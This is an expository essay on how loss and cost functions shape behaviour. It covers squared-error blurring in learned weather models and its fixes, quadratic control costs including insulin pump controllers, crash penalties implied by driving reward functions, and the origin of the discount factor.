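The derivative with respect to σ is 2σ − 2ρ, so the loss is smallest at σ = ρ, where it equals 1 − ρ². A forecast as variable as the real weather has σ = 1 and a loss of 2 − 2ρ. If ρ is 0.6, the forecast with the lowest loss has 60% of the real variability and a loss of 0.64, while the realistic one has a loss of 0.80. If ρ is below 0.5, the realistic forecast has a higher loss than forecasting the long-run average every day, which has a loss of 1.

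The same formula explains which details disappear. A weather map is a sum of waves of different lengths, much as a sound is a sum of tones, and the squared error of the map is the sum of the squared errors of its waves. Waves thousands of kilometres long stay predictable for days, so their ρ is close to 1. Shorter waves become unpredictable sooner, so a model trained on squared error weakens them, and it weakens more of them in longer-range forecasts.

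Subich and colleagues observed this during the training of a coarse version of GraphCast. For temperature waves about 400 km long, the ratio of forecast to real amplitude soon approached the correlation and then followed it. The model first learned to blur these waves, then gradually sharpened them as it learned to predict them. Extending the training from 6-hour to 72-hour forecasts increased the blurring at longer range.

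Other weather models show the same pattern as GraphCast. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, ran ten learned weather models and found that every one trained on squared error was missing fine-scale energy. These models can also make errors other than blurring. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments*, tested three of them on the conditions around ten strong Oklahoma tornadoes. Extreme values faded as the lead time grew from one day to seven, but FuXi also overpredicted the size of some quantities.

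### Retraining GraphCast on an altered loss

The loss in the derivation can also be written as

σ² + 1 − 2σρ = (σ − 1)² + 2σ(1 − ρ).

The first term penalizes the wrong amount of variability, and the second penalizes variability in the wrong places. Because the second term is multiplied by σ, a model can reduce it by making the forecast less variable. Subich and colleagues prevented this by replacing that σ with the larger of the forecast's variance, σ², and the real weather's variance, 1. The table shows the effect when ρ is 0.6.

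| Variability of forecast (real weather: 1) | Squared error | Altered loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

The realistic forecast now scores best, whatever the correlation. The full version applies this formula to each wavelength separately and sums the results. It has no settings to tune and is still zero only for a perfect forecast.

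Subich and colleagues continued training the public version of GraphCast on ECMWF's records of the atmosphere from 2016 to 2021, first on single six-hour steps and then on forecasts of up to three days. This took 26.2 days on one graphics processor, compared with about a year to train a model of similar size from scratch. They compared the original and retrained models on the weather of 2022.

The main result is that GraphCast's effective resolution, roughly the shortest wave it represents realistically, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. The gain is large, but a ratio of the two figures would be misleading because they rest on different criteria. In five-day forecasts, the original model had lost a quarter of the real energy in waves about 1,250 km long. The retrained model doesn't lose energy in this way, so its limit of 160 km is instead the length below which its long-range forecasts contain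 more energy than the real atmosphere. Garg and colleagues call the improvement larger than any that a new model architecture has produced.

Five days ahead, both models placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its actual position, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Over the tropical cyclones of June to September 2022, the two models were equally accurate about position, but the original increasingly underestimated intensity at longer lead times. The retrained model kept storms about as strong as they were in ECMWF's records, which are somewhat weak compared with observations. This makes sense because wind patterns thousands of kilometres across steer a cyclone, while its strength depends on much smaller features.

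Checks against North American weather stations gave a similar result for surface wind. The original model's five-day forecasts were too calm across the range from light to strong winds, and the retrained model corrected this. Surface temperature forecasts barely changed, probably because temperature depends heavily on the height of the ground, which the model is always given. Rainfall forecasts became slightly worse at short range. Rain is patchy and never negative, so splitting it into waves works poorly.

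Subich and colleagues repeated the extra training once with squared error and once with absolute error, to check that the training alone hadn't sharpened the forecasts. The model trained on squared error stayed blurred, and the one trained on absolute error was only moderately sharper. Absolute error doesn't solve the problem because the median of many possible storms is also smoother than any one of them, and in the five-square example the median has no storm in any square.

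### Sharpening winds and rain

The UK's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute tried a version of Subich's loss on their own model, described in *FastNet* (Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues, 2025). They used a coarser grid, with points about 100 km apart, and added a stage of training on the altered loss. Typical errors rose by only a few percent, and the forecasts kept much more fine detail. The retrained model forecast Hurricane Ian's peak winds more accurately from about five days ahead, though it still predicted too high a pressure at the storm's centre. It also tended to overestimate some extreme winds.

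Dunstan and colleagues then looked at how the loss applies to wind, which weather models usually describe by its eastward and northward speeds. Suppose the wind will certainly blow at 20 metres per second, but is equally likely to come from the south-west or the north-west. Its eastward speed is 14.1 metres per second either way, and its northward speed is either 14.1 or −14.1. The best forecast under squared error is 14.1 eastward and 0 northward. That is a wind of 14.1 metres per second, almost 30% too slow because the direction is uncertain.

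The FastNet team therefore scored speed and direction separately, and weighted speed errors five times as heavily as direction errors. Forecast speeds became more accurate, although the model still underestimated the very strongest winds. Directions became less accurate in strong winds, which the team attributes to prioritizing speed. A sailor and a wind-farm operator might choose different weights.

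A third change penalised errors in how sharply each quantity varies from place to place. This removed a honeycomb pattern that the model's internal grid had left in the winds around Storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe in November 2023. Used alone, the change worsened the squared error, partly because the model put the storm too far west at long range and incurred the double penalty. When the team combined all three changes, the model recovered at least some of the lost realism, with a squared error close to that of the original model.

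Rainfall needs a different repair. Hunt (2025), in *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!*, points out that squared error suits normally distributed errors, while rainfall is often exactly zero, never negative and occasionally enormous. He proposes the Tweedie deviance, a loss from a family of distributions in which the variance grows as a power p of the mean. If μ is the predicted rainfall and y the actual amount, the slope of the loss with respect to μ is

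−2(y − μ)/μᵖ.

Setting p to 0 gives squared error. Hunt's rainfall records gave values between about 1.2 for five-minute totals and 2 for monthly ones.

The average slope is zero when μ is the mean of y, so a perfectly informed model would make the same forecast under either loss. For an imperfect model, the choice of loss affects which errors training does most to reduce. With p = 1.5, the Tweedie penalty for forecasting 10 mm when 20 mm falls is about three times the penalty for forecasting 30 mm, whereas squared error penalises both equally. Hunt's argument that squared error penalises failures on heavy rain too lightly is right about forecasts that are too low compared with ones that are too high, but not about heavy rain compared with light rain. The penalty for forecasting 10 mm instead of 20 is 100 times the penalty for forecasting 1 mm instead of 2 under squared error, but only about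 3 times under the Tweedie loss.

Hunt tested the two losses on otherwise identical models. One model added detail to coarse rainfall maps around Beijing. With the Tweedie loss, it caught 60% of the heaviest 1% of rainfall, up from 50%, and its other scores barely changed. Another model predicted rain around Kolkata in half-hour steps. The Tweedie loss lowered its average error where rain fell by 2% at the first step and 16% at the fourth. The improvement grew because each forecast builds on the one before. Each test covered a single month in one region, and the Beijing result does not count how often the model predicted heavy rain that never came.

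### Scoring a set of forecasts

All of these repairs still produce a single forecast. Forecasting centres have long also run ensembles, sets of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions or random disturbances. Each forecast can contain a full-strength storm, and the differences between forecasts show the uncertainty about where it will go. If 10 of 50 forecasts put the storm over a town, the town's chance of being hit is roughly 20%.

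Early attempts to build ensembles from models trained on squared error produced forecasts that were too alike. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, describe how ECMWF instead trained a model to produce a good ensemble directly. Its loss is based on the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For forecasts x₁ to x_M of an outcome y,

CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ|xⱼ − y| − (1/2M²) ΣⱼΣₖ|xⱼ − xₖ|.

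The first term is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome. The second subtracts an amount that grows with the distance between the forecasts. Suppose the wind in one square is equally likely to be 0 or 20. Two identical forecasts of 10 are always 10 away from the outcome and have no spread, so they score 10. Forecasts of 0 and 20 are also 10 away on average, but subtracting 5 for their spread gives a score of 5, so making both forecasts fainter no longer helps.

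With only one forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. The CRPS is also the Brier score for the statement "the outcome will be at or below z", added up over every value of z, which makes it a proper scoring rule. ECMWF uses a slightly adjusted version that corrects for having few forecasts.

During training, the model makes two or four forecasts from the same starting state, each with different random noise, and the loss is calculated on the set as a whole. Once trained, it can make any number of forecasts. Lang and colleagues found no visible blurring in its forecasts ten days ahead, while the version of AIFS trained on squared error steadily lost detail. Most of the new model's scores for the lower and middle atmosphere were 5% to 20% better than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. On the finer grid, its rainfall forecasts were better than the ensemble's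 for about eight days and worse after that.

The model did worse in the stratosphere because of another choice in the loss. Each level of the atmosphere is weighted in proportion to its air pressure, so in the finer-grid version an error at 50 hectopascals, about 20 km up, counts one-twentieth as much as the same scaled error near the ground. The CRPS does not determine these weights, though most people would accept the trade-off.

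The CRPS also shows how much Subich's sharper forecasts improved on the original GraphCast's. The researchers built makeshift ensembles from forecasts started at different times and scored their five-day predictions of temperature at a height of about 1.5 km. The original GraphCast scored 0.691, where lower is better. Extra training on ordinary squared error lowered the score to 0.664, and training on the altered loss lowered it to 0.653, so about 70% of the improvement came from the extra training. For wind at the same height, the altered loss did no better than the original model, and absolute error did better than both. Realistic cyclones are a good reason to alter the loss, but altering it doesn't guarantee large gains for every variable.

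ECMWF put the ensemble model into operation on 1 July 2025 under the name AIFS ENS (ECMWF 2025). It produces 51 forecasts at a time and runs alongside the physics-based system. On 12 May 2026 ECMWF upgraded AIFS Single, AIFS ENS and the physics model together. ECMWF's *Newsletter No 187* (2026) describes the aim as combining the two kinds of modelling rather than replacing one with the other. The learned models still depend on the physics-based system for their training data and the starting point of each forecast. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have adopted CRPS training for their own newer models.

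The new loss has not fixed everything. ECMWF's list of known problems with AIFS ENS includes predictions of tiny amounts of rain in deserts and forecasts that often differ from each other too much, given the size of their errors.

### Who wants a smooth forecast

The blurred map is the right one for some users. If gas demand falls linearly as temperature rises, a supplier estimating average demand needs only the mean temperature, and a realistic forecast with a cold front in the wrong place would serve her worse. The case for the blurred map is weaker when the relationship isn't linear. The power in the wind grows with the cube of its speed, so the mean speed isn't enough to calculate the mean power. If the speed is equally likely to be 0 or 20, the mean of the cubes is 4,000, but the cube of the mean is only 1,000.

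The defence is weakest for extreme weather, where findings conflict. Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI models were worse than a physics-based model at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, while others found the same kinds of AI models equal or better. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced much of the disagreement to the evaluation metric.

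They compared three AI models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics model, on forecasts from 708 starting times in 2022. A record was a value more extreme than any at the same place in the same month from 1979 to 2017. In the table, "missed" is the percentage of actual records that the model failed to forecast, and "false" is the percentage of the records it forecast that didn't happen. The figures combine forecasts from one to ten days ahead over land outside Antarctica.

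| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Cold: missed | Cold: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47 | 65 | 49 | 46 | 62 | 62 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 50 | 94 | 43 | 96 | 76 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 50 | 70 | 37 | 91 | 68 |
| Aurora | 73 | 29 | 65 | 22 | 90 | 36 |

The AI models miss far more records, as one would expect from forecasts close to a mean or median. The physics model mostly raises more false alarms. For every 100 heat records that occurred, it forecast 152, of which 53 were correct. Aurora, one of the AI models, forecast 38, of which 27 were correct.

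Zhang and colleagues scored only the forecasts for occasions when a record occurred. When Biegert and colleagues did the same with squared error, the physics model generally scored better for heat, cold and wind. But this method leaves out false alarms. Someone who forecast record heat every day would score very well, since the best strategy is to forecast the average of the record-breaking values whether or not a record is likely. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Hunt's figure for heavy rain around Beijing has the same weakness, though his other scores did not suggest that the model was simply predicting more rain everywhere.

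Another metric reverses the ranking. It splits squared error into parts below and above the record and keeps only the part above. This metric also counts false alarms, and at longer range the physics model does considerably worse than all three AI models. But it has its own bias, because it penalizes false alarms more than misses. If the record is 40 °C, the penalty is 1 for forecasting 39 when 41 occurs and 3 for forecasting 41 when 39 occurs. A health service preparing for a heatwave would probably want the opposite ratio. The metric also favors forecasts of the mean, which is what squared error trains AI models to produce.

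Someone who knows her costs can use the table to compare the models more directly. Suppose a missed heat record costs her k times as much as a false alarm, and she takes each forecast at face value. For every 100 heat records, the physics model costs her 47k + 99 and Aurora costs her 73k + 11. The physics model is better for her if k is above about 3.3, and Aurora is better if it is below. For cold and wind records, the threshold is about 2. Many users of extreme-weather warnings must have a k well above these values, so the AI models' high miss rates are a defect for them.

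But she can correct the forecasts for known errors. If a model usually runs a degree too cool in heatwaves, she can treat its forecast of 39 °C as a warning of 40 °C. Biegert and colleagues tested how much such corrections could help by converting each trained model's forecasts into the probabilities that best fitted the outcomes. Most of the gap between the models then disappeared, which suggests that their forecasts contain similar information about extremes in different forms. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used the same approach on a somewhat different set of models and found GraphCast and FuXi more informative than the physics model in most settings. The conversion handles one place and one quantity at a time, so it can't add a storm that is missing from the forecast map.

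Both comparisons concern single forecasts. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared ensembles instead in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, and the AI models clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat in every region and at every lead time they examined. The AI models also missed fewer records. *Beyond the record* (2026) reached a similar conclusion across most variables. Garg and colleagues, whose lead authors work for an energy trading firm, argue that all models trained on past data underestimate records, and underestimate them more when the record is broken by a wider margin. Both can be true, because an AI model can underestimate the worst heatwaves and still forecast them better than a physics-based model does.

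Modelers who train on a proper score also have to choose which events to get right. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model on proper scores to forecast British wind speeds. None gave reliable probabilities for extreme winds, even when the models were made more flexible. Adding a penalty for unreliable extreme forecasts improved their reliability but made forecasts of ordinary winds less reliable.

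## Quadratic costs in control, from regulators to insulin pumps

A control system takes actions, unlike a weather model, which only predicts. An autopilot reads an aircraft's heading and moves the rudder, which changes the next heading. Its loss function therefore has to penalize corrections as well as errors. Since about 1960 the standard choice has been a quadratic cost, which squares both.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

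Suppose the water in a tank is x(t) centimetres above its target level at step t, and a pump changes the level by u(t) before the next step:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t).

If squared deviations have a weight of 1 and squared corrections have a weight of r, the total cost is the sum of x(t)² + r·u(t)² over all future steps. The problem is to find the series of corrections that minimizes this cost.

Doubling the starting deviation and every correction multiplies the cost by four, so the lowest possible cost from a deviation x must be Px² for some number P. That cost consists of this step's cost plus the lowest possible cost from wherever the level ends up:

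Px² = minimum over u of [x² + ru² + P(x + u)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Px/(P + r). Substituting this into the equation gives P² = P + r, which can be solved with the quadratic formula. If r is 1, P is 1.618 and the best correction is 0.618 times the deviation, in the opposite direction. Engineers call this multiple the gain. If r is 10, the gain is only 0.270. Starting from 10 centimetres too high, the controller with r = 1 brings the level to about 0.2 centimetres from the target in four steps, while the one with r = 10 is still 2.8 centimetres off.

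Describing an aircraft's state takes many numbers, and the aircraft has several controls. P then becomes a table of numbers, and the equation for it becomes the Riccati equation, which a computer can solve. Each correction is still a fixed weighted sum of the deviations. Engineers call this controller the linear-quadratic regulator.

### Why engineers chose the square

The engineer Rudolf Kalman published the definitive version in 1960. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, write that earlier solutions relied on frequency analysis and were hard to turn into efficient algorithms, especially for systems with several inputs and outputs. Kalman's equations suited the new digital computers, and the Apollo programme adopted them almost at once.

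*The Theory of Optimal Control and the Calculus of Variations*, the text of a lecture Kalman gave that October, introduces the regulator as an example of a class of problems that "can be completely solved". Another example in the lecture shows how unusual that was. The task is to bring an oscillator to rest as quickly as possible, using a push that can't exceed a strength of 1. The best rule is always to push at full strength, in a direction that depends on which side of a chain of semicircles the oscillator falls when its position and velocity are plotted. This problem has only two variables, but its first rigorous solution was a doctoral dissertation in 1952. With a quadratic cost and no limit on the push, one formula covers any number of variables.

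The effort term also has a mathematical purpose. Kalman pointed out that without it the problem may have no solution. If effort is not penalized and a controller can act at any instant, a harder and shorter push always does better, so no push is the best. An effort weight in a published design may therefore have little to do with the price of fuel.

Athans (1972) wrote in *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem* that aerospace engineers wanted as little calculation as possible during flight. The regulator suited them because its gains can all be computed beforehand. Dynamic programming, the general method for optimal control under uncertainty, needed more memory than any computer he could foresee.

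Athans also justified quadratic costs on grounds other than convenience. Engineers usually replace the equations of motion with a linear approximation around the desired path, and the error of that approximation grows roughly with the square of the deviations and corrections. Penalising those squares keeps the system where the linear model is accurate. This is a good argument for a spacecraft that stays close to its planned path. But it bases the penalty for a deviation on how much accuracy the model loses, which may have little to do with how much the deviation harms the passengers. Athans admitted that, by the same reasoning, a designer who preferred a quadratic model ought to use a cubic cost, and observed that the linear-quadratic problem has a "nice" solution.

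### What the cost implies

The square of −10 is the square of 10, so the regulator treats an overflowing tank and an empty one as equally bad. It also sets no hard limit on the water level. If the tank overflows at 30 centimetres above the target, a level of 31 is penalized only slightly more than a level of 29. Corrections are unlimited too. A deviation ten times as large produces a correction ten times as large, even if no pump could deliver it. Athans deliberately left hard limits out of his method because random disturbances would sometimes break them anyway.

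Another consequence is harder to spot. Suppose that rain and leaks add a random amount w to the level at each step, with an average of zero and a variance of s². The expected squared deviation at the next step is

E[(x + u + w)²] = (x + u)² + s².

The noise raises the cost by an amount that the controller can't influence, so the best correction is the same as before. With an effort weight of 1, the gain is 0.618 in both calm weather and a storm. The economist Herbert Simon proved a general version of this result in 1956, and Henri Theil extended it the following year. Economists and engineers call it certainty equivalence, because the best policy treats the expected future as if it were certain. The result saved a great deal of computing, since a planner needs only the averages of future disturbances.

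It also means that the controller leaves no extra margin for error when the surroundings become less predictable, as it would with a lopsided cost. Suppose corrections carry no penalty, and each centimetre below the target is penalised three times as heavily as each centimetre above. By the shopkeeper's rule for choosing stock, the controller should aim high enough that the level falls below the target only a quarter of the time. If the noise follows a bell curve, this means aiming 0.7 centimetres above the target when the standard deviation is 1 centimetre, and almost 7 centimetres above when it is 10.

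Certainty equivalence applies only to noise that adds to the level. If the pump is unreliable, so that a correction u changes the level by bu, where b varies randomly around 1 with variance v, the expected squared deviation is (x + u)² + vu². Larger corrections create more uncertainty, so the quadratic cost does make the controller more cautious. With an effort weight of 1 and a standard deviation of one half for b, the best gain falls from 0.618 to 0.554.

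### Doyle's counterexample

Engineers had a reason to trust the regulator even when their models were slightly wrong. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, list the regulator's stability margins among the reasons for its popularity. A regulator that acts continuously and can measure the whole state of the system keeps that system stable even if its corrections are half as strong as the designer assumed, or stronger by any factor.

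Real sensors measure only part of the state, and with errors. Engineers therefore estimate the full state with the Kalman filter, which minimises the expected squared error of the estimate, and apply the regulator's gains to the estimates. The filter and the regulator are each optimal, and so is their combination, as long as the model is exactly right. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that the combination has no guaranteed stability margins against errors in the model.

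John Doyle's counterexample is a system with two state variables, only one of which the sensor measures. Let q be the weight on deviations relative to effort, and σ the strength of the disturbances relative to the measurement noise. Doyle's formulas imply that the system becomes unstable if the control is stronger than the designer assumed by a fraction of more than

1/[(2 + √(4 + q))(2 + √(4 + σ))].

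An excess of 5.6% is enough when q and σ both equal 1, and only 0.7% is enough when both equal 100. Engineers of the time often lowered the effort weight or assumed more noise to make a controller less sensitive to model errors, but in this example both changes make it more sensitive.

Squaring is only part of the problem. The cost is averaged over the disturbances in one model and has no term for the possibility that the model is wrong. An asymmetric cost averaged over the same model would also omit that possibility. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of every design, and suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter. Later methods, such as H-infinity control, include worst-case behaviour in the objective.

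### Weights as knobs

Control engineers have a good reply to anyone who reads values into their cost functions, which is that they choose the weights by trial and error, not to express what a deviation is worth. They pick some weights, simulate the controller, and adjust the weights until they like the result. Athans described this as the usual practice and reported no universal agreement on how to pick the weights for a given application. A common starting point is Bryson's rule, named after the engineer Arthur Bryson, which divides each squared quantity by the square of its largest acceptable value.

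For the tank, suppose the largest acceptable deviation is 10 centimetres and the largest acceptable correction is 3. The weights are then 1/100 and 1/9, which is the same as an effort weight of 11.1 with a deviation weight of 1. The gain is 0.258, so a deviation of 10 produces a correction of 2.6, which is within the limit. But the rule uses the limits only to set the weights and does not enforce them, so a deviation of 20 produces a correction of 5.2, which exceeds the limit of 3.

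In 1964 Kalman studied the inverse problem of finding which cost functions make a given controller optimal. For the tank, any gain K between 0 and 1 is optimal if the effort weight is (1 − K)/K². An engineer who has found by experiment that a gain of 0.5 works well can then choose an effort weight of 2 and call the controller optimal. For linear systems with a single control, Kalman proved that a stable linear rule is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if its feedback doesn't magnify the effect of variations in the components at any frequency.

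Even that condition disappears if the quadratic cost can include a product of deviation and correction. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed that every linear rule based on the current state is optimal for some cost of this kind. For the tank, one such cost is (u + Kx)², which is zero whenever the controller follows the rule u = −Kx.

These results support the engineers' reply, because adjusting the weights can produce any linear rule they might want. For the same reason, the fact that a rule is "optimal" is almost no reason to recommend it. Engineers actually choose a rule by judging simulations, and their judgement is only as good as the set of situations they thought to simulate.

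The knobs can also only produce a linear rule. Reversing the sign of the deviation always reverses the correction and leaves its size unchanged, so no setting produces a gentle response to a high level and a fast response to a low one.

### Pricing high and low blood sugar

People with type 1 diabetes need such a controller because their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated system measures glucose every few minutes and adjusts the dose from an insulin pump. The task is difficult partly because a person's insulin needs can vary widely from day to day. *Coming of age* (Thabit and Hovorka, 2016) reports a range from a third of the usual amount to three times as much.

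Suppose the target glucose level is 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Readings of 170 and 50 are both 60 away from it, so a quadratic cost gives each a penalty of 3,600. But 170 is within the range of 70 to 180 that doctors commonly aim for, while a person at 50 needs sugar immediately and may become confused or, if glucose keeps falling, lose consciousness. A low reading is also harder for the pump to correct, because it can add insulin but can't remove it, so the most it can do is stop delivering more.

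Changing the weights doesn't help, since it multiplies both costs by the same number. Raising the target to 140 helps because the cost becomes 8,100 for the reading of 50 and only 900 for the reading of 170. But a healthy reading of 110 then also has a cost of 900, so the controller will hold glucose higher than it needs to be.

A better fix is to change the scale. In the 1990s Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia developed a risk score for glucose readings, which *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing* gives in full. For a reading g in mg/dL,

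risk = 10 × {1.509 × [(ln g)^1.084 − 5.381]}².

This is still a squared function, but the logarithm stretches the low end of the scale and compresses the high end before the squaring, so the lowest risk is at 112.5. Readings of 70 and 180 carry equal risk on this scale, according to the report of the *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose*.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Squared deviation from 110 | Risk score |
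|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,600 | 22.5 |
| 70 | 1,600 | 7.8 |
| 110 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 170 | 3,600 | 6.0 |
| 180 | 4,900 | 7.7 |
| 250 | 19,600 | 22.4 |
| 300 | 36,100 | 34.0 |

The squared deviation makes 300 ten times as bad as 50, while the risk score makes it one and a half times as bad. Some evidence also supports the score. An index of low blood sugar averages the risk over all readings, counting those that aren't low as zero. *Diabetes Technology* reports that this index typically accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance in significant episodes of low blood sugar over the next three to six months. Like any average, the index also makes a trade-off, counting one reading of 50 about as much as three readings of 70.

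Researchers disagree about how much more heavily the scale should penalize low readings than high ones. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, which used Kovatchev's score to evaluate a learned controller, also gives a rival formula, the Magni risk function. A reading of 50 is about four times as bad as a reading of 170 on Kovatchev's scale and about 27 times as bad on Magni's. Magni's scale also puts the safest level at 139 instead of 112.5. Replacing the plain square removes an obviously wrong trade-off, but someone still has to decide how to weigh low readings against high ones.

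### Zones, limits and current pumps

Many automated insulin systems use model predictive control. At each step, the controller predicts glucose a few hours ahead, finds the series of doses with the lowest cost, gives the first dose and starts again with the next reading. Because a computer solves the problem afresh each time, the designer no longer needs a cost that can be minimized with a formula, and can set firm limits on the dose.

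One variant applies no penalty while glucose stays inside a zone, so that the pump doesn't react to harmless fluctuations. With a zone alone, the penalty is still symmetric. If the zone runs from 80 to 140, readings of 50 and 170 are both 30 outside it and receive the same penalty.

In 2016 Ravi Gondhalekar, Eyal Dassau and Francis Doyle (not the Doyle of the counterexample) combined a zone with asymmetric penalties on the insulin itself. Their controller penalizes insulin delivery above the patient's usual background rate differently from delivery below it, so a designer can make it quick to cut insulin before a low and cautious about adding insulin after a high. The tank's single effort weight didn't allow this, because making the controller more cautious in one direction also made it slower in the other. The insulin controller also had hard limits on dosing that changed with the time of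 day, and the team tested it in a clinical trial with 32 people.

Trials of predictive controllers show that they can keep low readings rare. *Safety and Performance of the Omnipod Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports on 36 adults, adolescents and children who used one for 96 hours in a supervised hotel or rental home, with unrestricted meals. They spent about 2% of the time below 70 mg/dL, but only the adults had a statistically significant improvement over their usual treatment the week before. Time at 250 mg/dL or above fell significantly in adolescents, to 3.5%, about a third of the earlier level, and in children, to 8.6%, about half the earlier level.

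These results don't show how much of the benefit came from the cost function. The controller also brought frequent measurements and automatic adjustments, which would probably help with a plain quadratic cost function too. Pooling more trials of this kind wouldn't settle the matter. *Effectiveness and safety of a model predictive control (MPC) algorithm* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) set out to combine randomised trials that compared automated systems with conventional treatment. Isolating the cost function's effect would require running the same pump with two different cost functions.

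Commercial pumps leave part of the choice to the patient. Omnipod 5, on sale in the United States since 2022, lets users set a target between 110 and 150 mg/dL. Someone who lives alone and fears a low during the night can choose a higher target and accept higher glucose. Control-IQ, which grew out of the Virginia group's research, normally aims to keep predicted glucose between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL. The lower limit, 112.5, is the safest point on Kovatchev's scale.

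### The crash rate that a driving reward accepts

Self-driving cars raise the same problem with higher stakes. Researchers often train driving software by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions in a simulator and learns to collect as much reward as possible. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed. Most driving rewards, though not quadratic, are weighted sums without absolute limits, like the regulator's cost, so enough progress can outweigh the penalty for a crash.

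In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined ten published reward functions in detail to work out how much progress is enough to offset the risk of a crash. For the nine that allowed the calculation, they added up the total reward for three trips: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it crashes halfway there, and one in which it never leaves its parking space.

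Anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it out to a certain crash. Seven of the nine rewards rank the crash higher. In one of them, for driving through a roundabout, the car earns 5 points per tenth of a second at the ideal speed and loses 10 points for a collision, so a fifth of a second of driving pays for the crash. The total is 601.5 for crashing halfway and −50 for staying parked. (One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody.)

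For the other two rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are equally good. If a fraction p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash, this happens when

reward for parking = p × reward for success + (1 − p) × reward for crashing.

One of the two rewards is for turning at an intersection, a trip of about 20 metres. It gives 0.8 for success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for staying parked until time runs out. Driving and parking have the same expected reward when the probability of success is 0.835, or about five successful turns for every crash. The reward therefore favours driving if the car averages more than 0.11 km per crash. For the other reward, which is for driving through crowds, the threshold is 1.02 km per crash.

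For comparison, the researchers estimated crash rates for American drivers, including drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would be acceptable, which implies that the teenagers drive roughly 2,000 km per crash.

By the same equation, the penalty for a crash at the intersection would have to be about 180,000 points, instead of 10, to match the drunk teenager. At 20 metres a turn, 2,000 km is 100,000 successful turns, each worth 1.8 points more than staying parked.

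The calculations rely on some guesses about speeds and distances, and they leave out the discounting that nearly all of the papers used in training. But the gaps are so large that better guesses would hardly change the conclusion. That conclusion is about what would be acceptable under the rewards, not how often the trained cars crashed.

Researchers might defend a small crash penalty on the grounds that it helps software learn to drive. Software that has only begun to learn crashes constantly, and with a penalty of 180,000 it might learn never to leave the parking space. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting with software that already drives fairly well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

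The engineers' reply about knobs also applies here. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the software drove acceptably. But while a regulator's behaviour follows from a few gains that an engineer can inspect, driving software learns a far more complicated rule, and a reward that produced decent driving in tests may produce different behaviour after longer training or on different roads. Of 19 papers in the wider survey, 13 rewarded habits instead of outcomes. One reward, for instance, penalised every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

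Knox and colleagues propose expressing every consequence of a trip in money, so that the designer can add them up without inventing weights. Governments already put a monetary value on preventing a death, which the US Department of Transportation set at $11.6 million in 2020.

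## The discount factor in economics and reinforcement learning

Even with a price on every consequence of a trip, we still have to decide how much a consequence should count if it arrives next year instead of today. Economists and machine-learning researchers usually use a discount factor, γ, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ. Economists used this formula first, and the economist who introduced it had serious doubts about it.

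### Samuelson's simplification

Nineteenth-century economists had many explanations for why people want things sooner. John Rae, writing in 1834, mentioned the uncertainty of life and the excitement of pleasures within reach. In a five-page article in 1937, Paul Samuelson replaced all of these with one number. In modern notation, he assumed that a person chooses the spending plan with the highest value of

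u(c₀) + γu(c₁) + γ²u(c₂) + …,

where u(c) is the satisfaction from spending c in one period.

Fievet (2021) shows in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure how much satisfaction people get from income. Their choices about when to spend it gave him a way to do this, but only if they discounted later satisfaction in "some simple regular fashion". He assumed a constant rate "in the first instance" and never went on to try another assumption.

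At the end of the article he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and he denied that the sum had any connection with welfare. According to Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, economists still adopted the formula almost at once to describe behaviour and to judge public policies, because they liked its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest. Later experiments found nearly every assumption behind it to be false in at least some situations, and people whose choices departed from the formula generally didn't think they had made a mistake.

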